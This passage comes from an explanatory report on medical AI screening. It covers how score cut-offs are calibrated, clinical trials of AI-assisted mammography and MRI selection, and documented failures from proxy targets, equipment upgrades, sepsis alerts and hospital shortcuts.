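The head scans show what happens when the reference diagnosis is wrong. Screening is especially prone to such errors because, as Fan and colleagues note, people whom a programme doesn't recall usually get no follow-up examination. Calibration therefore relies mostly on confirmed cases that somebody found. If the overlooked cancers also tend to get low scores, the calibration will underestimate the miss rate.

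The model must also stay the same, because the cut-off applies to the scores of one version of the software. An update that shifts the scores invalidates the old calibration, even if the new version is more accurate. The two versions of CAD4TB, for example, needed different cut-offs to result in the same number of tests.

Each calibration case should be a separate patient. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that treating several coughs from one person as independent cases can make a guarantee misleading. Two hundred recordings from 40 people contain much less information than one recording from each of 200 people.

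The hardest assumption to meet is that future patients resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases, taken together, carries no information. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it. Their system checks retinal photographs for 24 diseases and estimates the risk that its reading is unsafe, meaning that it got the normal-or-abnormal decision wrong or missed a disease. It keeps the low-risk readings and refers the rest to an eye specialist. The researchers set the cut-off using conformal risk control on 384 photographs, with a limit of 5% on unsafe readings that the system keeps.

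On new photographs from the same collection, the rate of unsafe readings was 5.5%. Over many random re-splits of the data, it averaged 4.9%, so the guarantee, which applies to the average, held. Sulman and colleagues then applied the system to photographs of a different population, taken with different cameras. It referred far more of them, 87.4%, yet the rate of unsafe readings rose to 6.8%. Noisy reference diagnoses in that collection may account for part of the rise.

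If a programme knows how its new population differs, it can partly correct for the difference by weighting the calibration cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. If older patients are twice as common in the new population, each older calibration case counts twice. The guarantee then holds again, provided that patients with the same data are as likely to be sick in the new population as in the old one. A new scanner that changes how the same tumour looks would break that condition.

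Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only a very loose bound for arbitrary changes. The bound is the permitted rate plus, for each calibration case, a measure of how much that case's population differs from the new patient's. With 199 cases, a difference of 0.1% for each adds almost 20 percentage points, so in practice a programme that suspects a change has to collect new cases and calibrate again.

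### Errors as a share of whom

The 5% limit in RetinaGuard applies to unsafe readings as a share of all photographs, including those sent to a specialist. In the main test, the system kept 37.7% of the readings. Unsafe readings made up 5.5% of all photographs, so about 15% of the readings it kept were unsafe. In the outside population it kept only 12.6%, and by the same calculation more than half of those were unsafe. A specialist told only about the 5% limit would probably not expect either figure.

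A guarantee for everyone is particularly weak when the disease is rare. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give a formula for this. If at most a share α of all patients get a wrong result, and a share π have the disease, then the share of sick patients with a right result is at least

1 − α/π

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The worst case is that every error falls on a sick patient. In their data, π was 22.8%. A guarantee that 90% of all patients get a right result then secures only 56.1% for those with the condition. In breast screening, where π is about 0.6%, the same guarantee is compatible with missing every cancer.

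Li and colleagues examined this with records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. A model predicted who would die, and conformal calibration determined which patients the system could release without a doctor's review. When they adjusted the model to the lower death rate in this group, the share of patients needing review dropped from 100% to 42.5%, while the overall rate of correct results barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. Someone who monitored only those two figures would have considered the adjustment a success, but on average the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

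The obvious fix is to calibrate separately on the patients who died, just as a screening cut-off is calibrated on sick people. This reduced the share of those who died that the system released to 1.7%, but it sent 95.6% of all patients for review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, while a 10% limit requires at least nine. The study is small, retrospective and not about screening, so its percentages may not apply there, but the minimum of nine cases does because it comes from the formula alone.

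### The population and the patient

Even a guarantee that covers only sick people is about a group. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom are sick, and misses 5% of the sick, which is three people. If it clears about 9,000 people, including those three, the average risk after a clear result is 1 in 3,000. Both the 5% and the 1 in 3,000 are group averages, and a particular woman's risk after a clear result may be different. If she has dense breasts and the model performs badly on dense breasts, her risk is higher than the average.

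More data won't turn a guarantee that holds on average into one that holds for each person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for an individual are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. When patients' measurements vary continuously, no calibration case matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that the model fails on people exactly like her. As *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result, any method that is valid for every individual must give trivial predictions. A screening programme that insisted on such a guarantee would have to refer almost everyone, whatever their scores.

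Guarantees for subgroups are possible, but each requires sick cases from that subgroup. Suppose 15% of the people with a disease belong to a minority. A programme that misses 2% of the majority's cases and 22% of the minority's still has an overall miss rate of 5%. The programme could set a separate cut-off for the minority, but with 30 sick cases from that group and a 5% limit, conformal risk control permits no misses. The cut-off then has to go at the lowest score among the 30, so one sick patient with an unusually low score could force the programme to refer a large part of the group. To be 95% confident that the minority's miss rate is at most 5%, the programme would need 59 sick cases without a miss.

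A programme can also fail a group that nobody thought to check. Two methods try to find such groups automatically. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) aims to make guarantees more even without knowing sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. It notes that earlier methods often achieved fairness by making predictions much vaguer, which in screening would mean more people without a clear result. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) uses a neural network to search for groups that the standard guarantee serves badly. The paper notes that these groups may be harder to interpret than groups defined by age or sex. A programme might therefore protect a group better without being able to tell a doctor who belongs to it.

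## What trials of threshold-run screening found

Testing a system on stored cases shows how often its scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold, but not what happens once doctors and patients act on the rule. Radiologists may dismiss an alert, people may turn down the follow-up test, and some of the extra cancers found might never have caused trouble. To measure these effects, researchers have to use the rule in practice and compare the results with ordinary screening.

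### A pass mark fixed in advance

The IDx-DR trial had no comparison group, but Abràmoff and colleagues fixed its pass mark before it started. They required a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%, and the system passed with 87% and about 90%. A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that its product meets. The threshold was also locked, so nobody could raise one figure by lowering the other.

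The system only narrowly met the minimum sensitivity, and the trial could not rule out a true miss rate of 17%, which would put the system below that minimum. The trial measured only accuracy, so it could not show whether people who got the referral message went to an eye specialist, or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

### One reader or two

The largest randomised trial of a score-based rule is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran within Sweden's national programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in that programme, but in MASAI the AI's score determined whether one or two did.

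The software, Transpara, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its maker calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score, as *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If exactly a tenth scored 10, readings per 100 examinations would fall by 45%, from 200 to 110. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

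The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years. This is a sensible test of a rule that removes a reader, because many of the cancers that reader would have caught should surface before the next screening round. The cancer counts in this table come from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

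| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, in effect accepting up to a fifth more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the test for non-inferiority because the upper end of that interval was just below 1.20.

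The trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the two groups differed by only 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

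Press reports mostly did not mention that the reduction was statistically nonsignificant. The Telegraph India wrote that AI-supported mammography had reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%, and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* gave a rate "about 12 per cent lower". That is true of the women in the trial, but most readers will take it as an effect of the software. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. The same caution applies to the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI group had 38 tumours larger than two centimetres and the control group had 48, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

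The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many interval cancers surface later. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening.

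Random assignment should have given both groups about the same amount of disease, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the intervention group and 355 in the control group. Some of the extra cancers must be the kind that later screening will find in the control group, and some may be tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The European position paper favours earlier detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue. These findings are encouraging, but a slow-growing invasive tumour can also be harmless, and only later screening rounds can show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

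MASAI has a more basic limitation as evidence on whether rules are enough. The software also marked suspicious regions on the images, so the radiologists had a partial explanation of the score as well as a rule about who should read, and the trial can't separate their effects. Removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations would probably miss some cancers by itself, and the marks may have more than made up for that.

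Evidence from Korea suggests that marks alone can have a sizeable effect. In the AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist read each mammogram regardless of its score, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, or by 13.8%. In MASAI, detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The two programmes differ too much to subtract one figure from the other. A third group in MASAI, with the same rule but no marks, would have shown how much the marks contributed.

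The Straits Times also notes that the trial was limited to one country's programme, one type of X-ray machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers said in a statement that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so MASAI did not test a rule that lets software clear women without a radiologist.

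### Decision referral in daily use

Leibig and colleagues proposed a layout with two cut-offs, called "decision referral", in which a radiologist reads only the uncertain cases. In the German roll-out of Vara's product, radiologists still read every case, and the software only added a "normal" tag below the lower cut-off or an alert, called the "safety net", above the upper one. The PRAIM study of this roll-out covered 461,818 women.

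PRAIM was an observational study in which the two radiologists reading each examination each chose whether to use the viewer that displayed the software's results. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it. Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that this choice sometimes depended on the software's result. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations the software had tagged normal, then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group included a disproportionately high number of women with cancer.

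This ruined the original plan of analysis. Eisemann and colleagues tried several statistical methods on simulated data and adopted the only one that removed the bias and still had enough power. It gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, considering which radiologists read them and whether they had a normal tag. The adjustment changes the results a great deal:

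| | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without more recalls. In the raw figures, the AI group had 16% more recalls. Adjusting is clearly right because the raw figures compare different radiologists reading different cases, but the finding of no extra recalls depends entirely on it. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues ran the same analysis with a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The difference in detection was close to zero (0.8%), but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible.

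The counts within the AI group don't need this adjustment, and they show how radiologists treated each cut-off. The safety net marked the suspicious region only after the radiologist's own reading, so it could not influence the first impression. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases. Of these women, 541 had a recall and 204 had cancer, or one detected cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologist who saw the alert would otherwise have missed all 204, though the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

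Radiologists also overruled the normal tag. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is 94 needless recalls for each cancer, slightly below the ratio of 111 that Fan and colleagues inferred from European practice. By that standard, the overruling was worth the false alarms. It looks less attractive when reading time is included, because a single reading of all the tagged examinations, at an average of 39 seconds each, takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

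Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do. Compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher. This is PRAIM's closest test of the rule by itself, but it is hypothetical. It also leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study followed some women for only 200 days and has not yet reported interval cancers.

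The types of extra cancer found in PRAIM are another reason for caution. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was cancer in situ, which in some women never becomes dangerous. In MASAI, by contrast, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancer. The developers also updated PRAIM's AI models three times during the study, so its results cover several versions, and a bound on the miss rate calculated for one version would not have applied to the next.

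### Software as the second reader

A simpler rule keeps one radiologist for every examination and replaces the other with software. A score above the threshold counts as a suspicious reading. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this by comparing different combinations of readers on the same examinations. One radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%), and Eisemann and colleagues cite a 4% reduction in recalls. The software alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists (interval 7% fewer to 4% more), which was also within the limit for non-inferiority.

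The gain is much smaller than in MASAI, but the two studies tested different changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM to get a 13% increase in detection, but advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five National Health Service screening services. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). These sensitivities are lower than those in MASAI mainly because the researchers followed women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers from the next screening round, and scored a single reader's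 opinion instead of the programme's final decision. In a simulation where the software replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%.

A simulation of this kind can't show what further tests would have found in women whom the software flagged but both radiologists cleared years ago, because those women were never called back. More data of the same sort wouldn't help. A UK trial of AI as the second reader is under way and can provide this information, because doctors can follow up the software's flags while any cancer is still treatable.

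### A score that leads to an MRI scan

In the studies so far, the score affected who read a mammogram. ScreenTrustMRI, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used a score to decide who should be offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) after radiologists had found nothing on the mammogram. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone.

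The score, AISmartDensity, combines three models. One detects signs of cancer, one estimates how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and one estimates the woman's risk over the next five years. A high score therefore may not correspond to any spot on the image that a radiologist could check. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, reprints ScreenTrustMRI's early results, in which MRI found 36 cancers. For 16 of them, the tissue score or the risk score was higher than the score for signs of cancer. ScreenTrustMRI is the closest of these studies to a pure rule. Women above the cut-off were invited for an MRI scan, and nobody had to understand why they scored high, because the scan would check the result.

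Women could get an MRI scan only by joining the trial. In the early results, 4,103 of 59,354 women (6.9%) were above the cut-off. In the final analysis, 4,555 of 59,810 (7.6%) were above it, according to La Nación's *Cáncer de mama*. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to MRI and 652 to no MRI, and 559 had the scan. MRI detected 64 cancers per 1,000 scans.

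The final results, published in the Lancet on 30 November 2026, cover 27 months. The main outcome was "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other. At these rates, the hospital would have to offer MRI to about 47 such women to prevent one failure.

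This comparison is randomised, so it is good evidence that MRI helps women with very high scores. It doesn't directly test the score, because the trial didn't randomly assign women to selection by AI or by another method. Indirect evidence for the score is still fairly strong. UA.News' *Sweden* reports that slightly under 3 in 1,000 women with low scores had an early detection failure, about a ninth of the rate among high-scoring women without MRI. Some of that difference may reflect who volunteers for a trial.

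La Nación's headline that the algorithm cut late diagnoses by 80% is about right for the women who took part in the trial, but the effect on a whole programme would be smaller. If the trial's rates applied to everyone, 76 of every 1,000 women screened would have a very high score, and about 2 of those 76 would have an early detection failure without MRI. Another 2.7 failures would occur among the 924 women below the cut-off, whom the rule doesn't help. Scanning all 76 would prevent 1.6 of the 4.7 failures, or about a third. If only a third of the women accepted, as in the trial, the reduction would be about 12%. More might accept if the invitation guaranteed a scan instead of an even chance of one.

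Strand presents the method as nearly four times as efficient as selecting women by breast density, the usual basis for offering extra scans. The figure compares 64 cancers per 1,000 scans with 16.5 in DENSE, a Dutch trial of women with extremely dense breasts. Besides the selection method, the trials differed in the women's country and age range. An earlier study by the developers of AISmartDensity allows a fairer comparison, because it applied both methods to the same 65,325 past examinations. The AI's advantage there was smaller but still large. The top 8% of AI scores included 152 of the 455 cancers diagnosed within three years, 2.7 times the 57 in the top 8% on the best density measure.

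Hall also compares the drop in interval cancers in ScreenTrustMRI, 19.4 per 1,000 women, with the drop of 4.1 in DENSE, but the difference in populations matters here too. DENSE randomised the invitation, so it could also measure the effect on everyone invited, including women who declined. Interval cancers fell by half among everyone invited and by more than 80% among the women who had the scan. ScreenTrustMRI randomised only women who had already agreed, so it has no figure for everyone invited.

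The score has not yet had an outside test in practice. One hospital ran the trial, using one make of mammography machine. Strand, who led the trial, helped develop the software and owns shares in a company called ClearScanAI. Regulators have not authorised AISmartDensity for clinical use. UA.News reports that the researchers want longer follow-up before judging its effect on deaths or its value for money.

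### Cut-offs set by workload

In MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustMRI, the designers set the cut-offs as shares of examinations. In MASAI, Transpara's top score is meant for a tenth of examinations. In PRAIM, Vara's developers aimed for a normal tag on 60% and an alert on 1.5%. In ScreenTrustMRI, the cut-off for MRI was the top 8%, which matches the share of women in the highest category of breast density. A share is convenient because managers can use it to plan the number of readings or scans. But it doesn't come from weighing a missed cancer against a needless test, and each study tried only one setting.

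The results therefore support these rules without showing that the cut-offs are the best ones. The MRI yield of 64 per 1,000, for example, is an average across all the women scanned, and 36 cancers are too few to estimate the lower risk of women just above the cut-off. A hospital that could afford to scan 12% of women, or only 4%, would have to guess how many more or fewer cancers it would find.

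The shares in use also differed from those planned. The normal tag went to 56.7% of examinations instead of 60%, and the first MRI analysis selected 6.9% of women instead of 8%. When Google's software ran live at 12 British sites, without affecting anyone's care, its scores shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration. A manager who sees fewer women above a cut-off than planned can't tell from that number whether the women are healthier or the software now gives the same disease a lower score.

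## How a sound rule fails when the score beneath it is wrong

A programme can apply its threshold correctly to every patient and still refer the wrong people, because the rule uses whatever score the model produces. Researchers have traced such failures to a model that predicted the wrong thing, a cut-off that didn't suit the local X-ray machines, a model that ranked patients badly, and models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease.

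### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These care-management programmes are expensive, so software helps choose who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Their full study, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their family doctor, who received background data and considered whether the programme would help.

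The score predicted a patient's medical costs, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for illness because sick people generally cost more. But Black patients at the hospital cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, even though the model did not use race as an input.

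Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Checking its calibration against cost, its own target, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on Black patients in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. In a simulation, they replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no real model produced that result. They also trained new models on different targets and looked at the top 3% of scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The simulated figures appear in the study's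 abstract, but the figures from the trained models are a better guide to what a programme gains by correcting the target.

The correction also made the programme slightly worse at finding expensive patients. The top 3% of patients by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. The top 3% by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of spending and 14.8% of conditions.

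An audit of outcomes exposed the fault. The audit depended on system-level transparency, because the researchers had to know that the score predicted cost, and they needed diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the scores. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, and an actuarial society had even used it to rank the ten leading products. To find the fault, someone had to know the target and also ask whether a dollar of spending meant the same amount of illness in every group.

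Information about individual patients did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. This comparison doesn't directly test explanations, because the doctors saw background data and not the reasons for the score. But a case-level explanation might not have helped much either, because past diagnoses and treatment look like good reasons for a high score.

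The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a way to compare possible targets before building a full model. Its developers tried the method on 1,024 patients from the same kind of data. The method can only compare targets that someone has recorded.

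### A cut-off that did not suit the X-ray machines

Mia, a program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1. The company supplied a cut-off of 0.1117 for recalling a woman. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia on 55,916 past examinations from the screening service in Aberdeen, which used a model of X-ray machine that nobody had evaluated the program on.

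At the supplied cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, giving a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it about 95% of the time. The main problem was that the cut-off did not match the scores Mia produced from these machines.

The researchers gave the company 16,204 of the examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the company calculated a new cut-off of 0.2938. The researchers then plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each machine and found that it jumped at a particular date on four of the five. Hidden data stored with each image showed the cause: engineers had upgraded the software on those machines from version 1.7 to 1.8. At the new cut-off, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Nobody had changed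 Mia itself, and the radiologists' recall rate hardly moved.

The company therefore calculated two cut-offs, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for later ones. The table gives results for the 45,444 examinations that the company did not use to set these cut-offs. Sensitivity here includes only cancers that the service found at screening.

| | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
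| Mia, supplied cut-off | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Mia, two local cut-offs | 13.0% | 91.4% |
| First radiologist | 5.4% | 86.1% |

Changing the cut-offs would have avoided about 16,000 needless recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or one for every 760 recalls avoided. European radiologists appear to accept one missed cancer for every 111 recalls avoided, so the change would clearly have been worthwhile by that standard.

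The study used old images, so the fault harmed nobody. Had Mia replaced one of the two readers at the supplied cut-off, it would have disagreed with the radiologist on more than four in ten examinations, and a third reader would have had to settle each disagreement. The audit of recall rates revealed the fault, and equipment records showed its cause. Marks on a single image would have been little use, because a doctor who saw one on healthy tissue would have taken it for an ordinary false alarm and could not have known that an upgrade had tripled the number of false alarms.

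### An alert that missed most sepsis

In 2018, the American medical records company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any independent team had tested it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who did not, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic's documents put this figure at 76% to 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine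 patients*.

At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. About 2,550 of the stays involved sepsis. At these rates, about 840 of them would have triggered an alert in time and 1,710 would not. About 6,100 stays without sepsis would also have triggered an alert. Staff will have recognised many of the 1,710 cases on their own, so fewer patients than that went untreated.

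The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% for the same ranking measure across outside tests. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which is where doctors would most want help.

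*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge a model's performance across a population. Explaining each alert would not have solved this, because the patients the model missed had no alert to explain. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some alerts may partly have repeated a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. A doctor who saw "antibiotics" among the reasons for an alert might have noticed this weakness, but a published list of inputs would have revealed it to every hospital before installation.

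Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its ranking measure was between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version in the same places. The new version is more accurate but harder to follow, because it combines many decision trees, whereas the old one was a regression, a weighted sum that a person could in principle read. Hospitals needed outside tests to find out how good either version was.

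Even the better model needed a different threshold in each place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set it at 14 and another at 37, although both had trained the model on local data. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

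The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version of the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where staff did not see the scores. Of 198,494 visits, 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition used in research, 2.0% by the one used in public health surveillance, and 1.2% by one based on the rules for reporting hospital quality. The ranking measure was 89%, 85% and 94% respectively. With the research definition, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of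 cases, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A single accuracy figure quoted by a hospital is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of sepsis used.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

A model can also pass its tests by using a shortcut, a clue that has nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

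With such a difference, the hospital's name could almost serve as a test. A rule that referred everyone from Mount Sinai and nobody from the NIH would have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% on the combined images, even though it ignores the lungs.

Networks could easily learn this clue. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two hospitals. They also made heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The markers for the patient's left or right side were especially influential, but many other parts also helped identify the hospital.

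To test whether a pneumonia model would use this clue, the researchers built artificial training sets, each containing 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Compared with a model trained on equal rates, a model trained with one hospital's rate about ten times the other's did better on new images from the same two hospitals but worse on images from a third institution, in Indiana. The training sets differed only in how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis, so the model must have been using the hospital to make its predictions.

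The effect appeared in the original data too. A model trained on images from both hospitals ranked patients correctly 93.1% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only 81.5% on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (interval 74.5% to 88.5%) because the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Nobody used these models on patients. In a working programme, people with pneumonia at a hospital where it is rare would be at risk, because the model would use their location to lower their scores. An outside test exposed the shortcut and an experiment confirmed it, while the heat maps suggested how it might work. Calibrating a new cut-off on the two original hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut worked there. Even a test within one hospital can miss it, because the networks could also identify which department an X-ray came from, and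 departments differ in how many of their patients are ill.

### Why missed disease shows up late

A person who is referred has a further test, so a programme usually learns within weeks how many of its referrals were right. Missed disease takes much longer to find, and the Aberdeen researchers needed up to three years of follow-up to count it. Even then, clinicians had not yet reviewed 57 of the 138 interval cancers in the test set because of delays during the Covid pandemic.

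The Aberdeen upgrade raised the scores, so in a live programme it would have caused a surge in recalls within the first month. An upgrade that lowered scores would be harder to recognise as a fault. Suppose a hypothetical programme screens 5,000 women a month, 30 of whom have cancer, and a change of equipment lowers everyone's scores.

| Per month | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
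| Referrals | 223 | 117 |
| Cancers found | 24 | 18 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 15% |
| Specificity | 96% | 98% |

The programme now misses twice as many cancers, but a manager would see half as many referrals and a larger share of them justified, which both look like improvements. The manager could also see that fewer cancers are being found, but that number varies by about five from month to month by chance alone. The programme would need about four months of counts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this fall from random variation.

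The drop in referrals, by contrast, is much too large to be due to chance, and is visible in the first month. A programme that investigates only when referrals rise would ignore it, so the referral rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

Some faults leave the referral rate almost unchanged. If a new scanner blurred small tumours but not healthy tissue, the programme might find 18 cancers instead of 24, while referrals fell only from 223 to 217. Positive predictive value would then fall from 11% to 8%. When a programme misses more disease, its positive predictive value can rise or fall, depending on how healthy people's scores change.

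### A monitoring scheme

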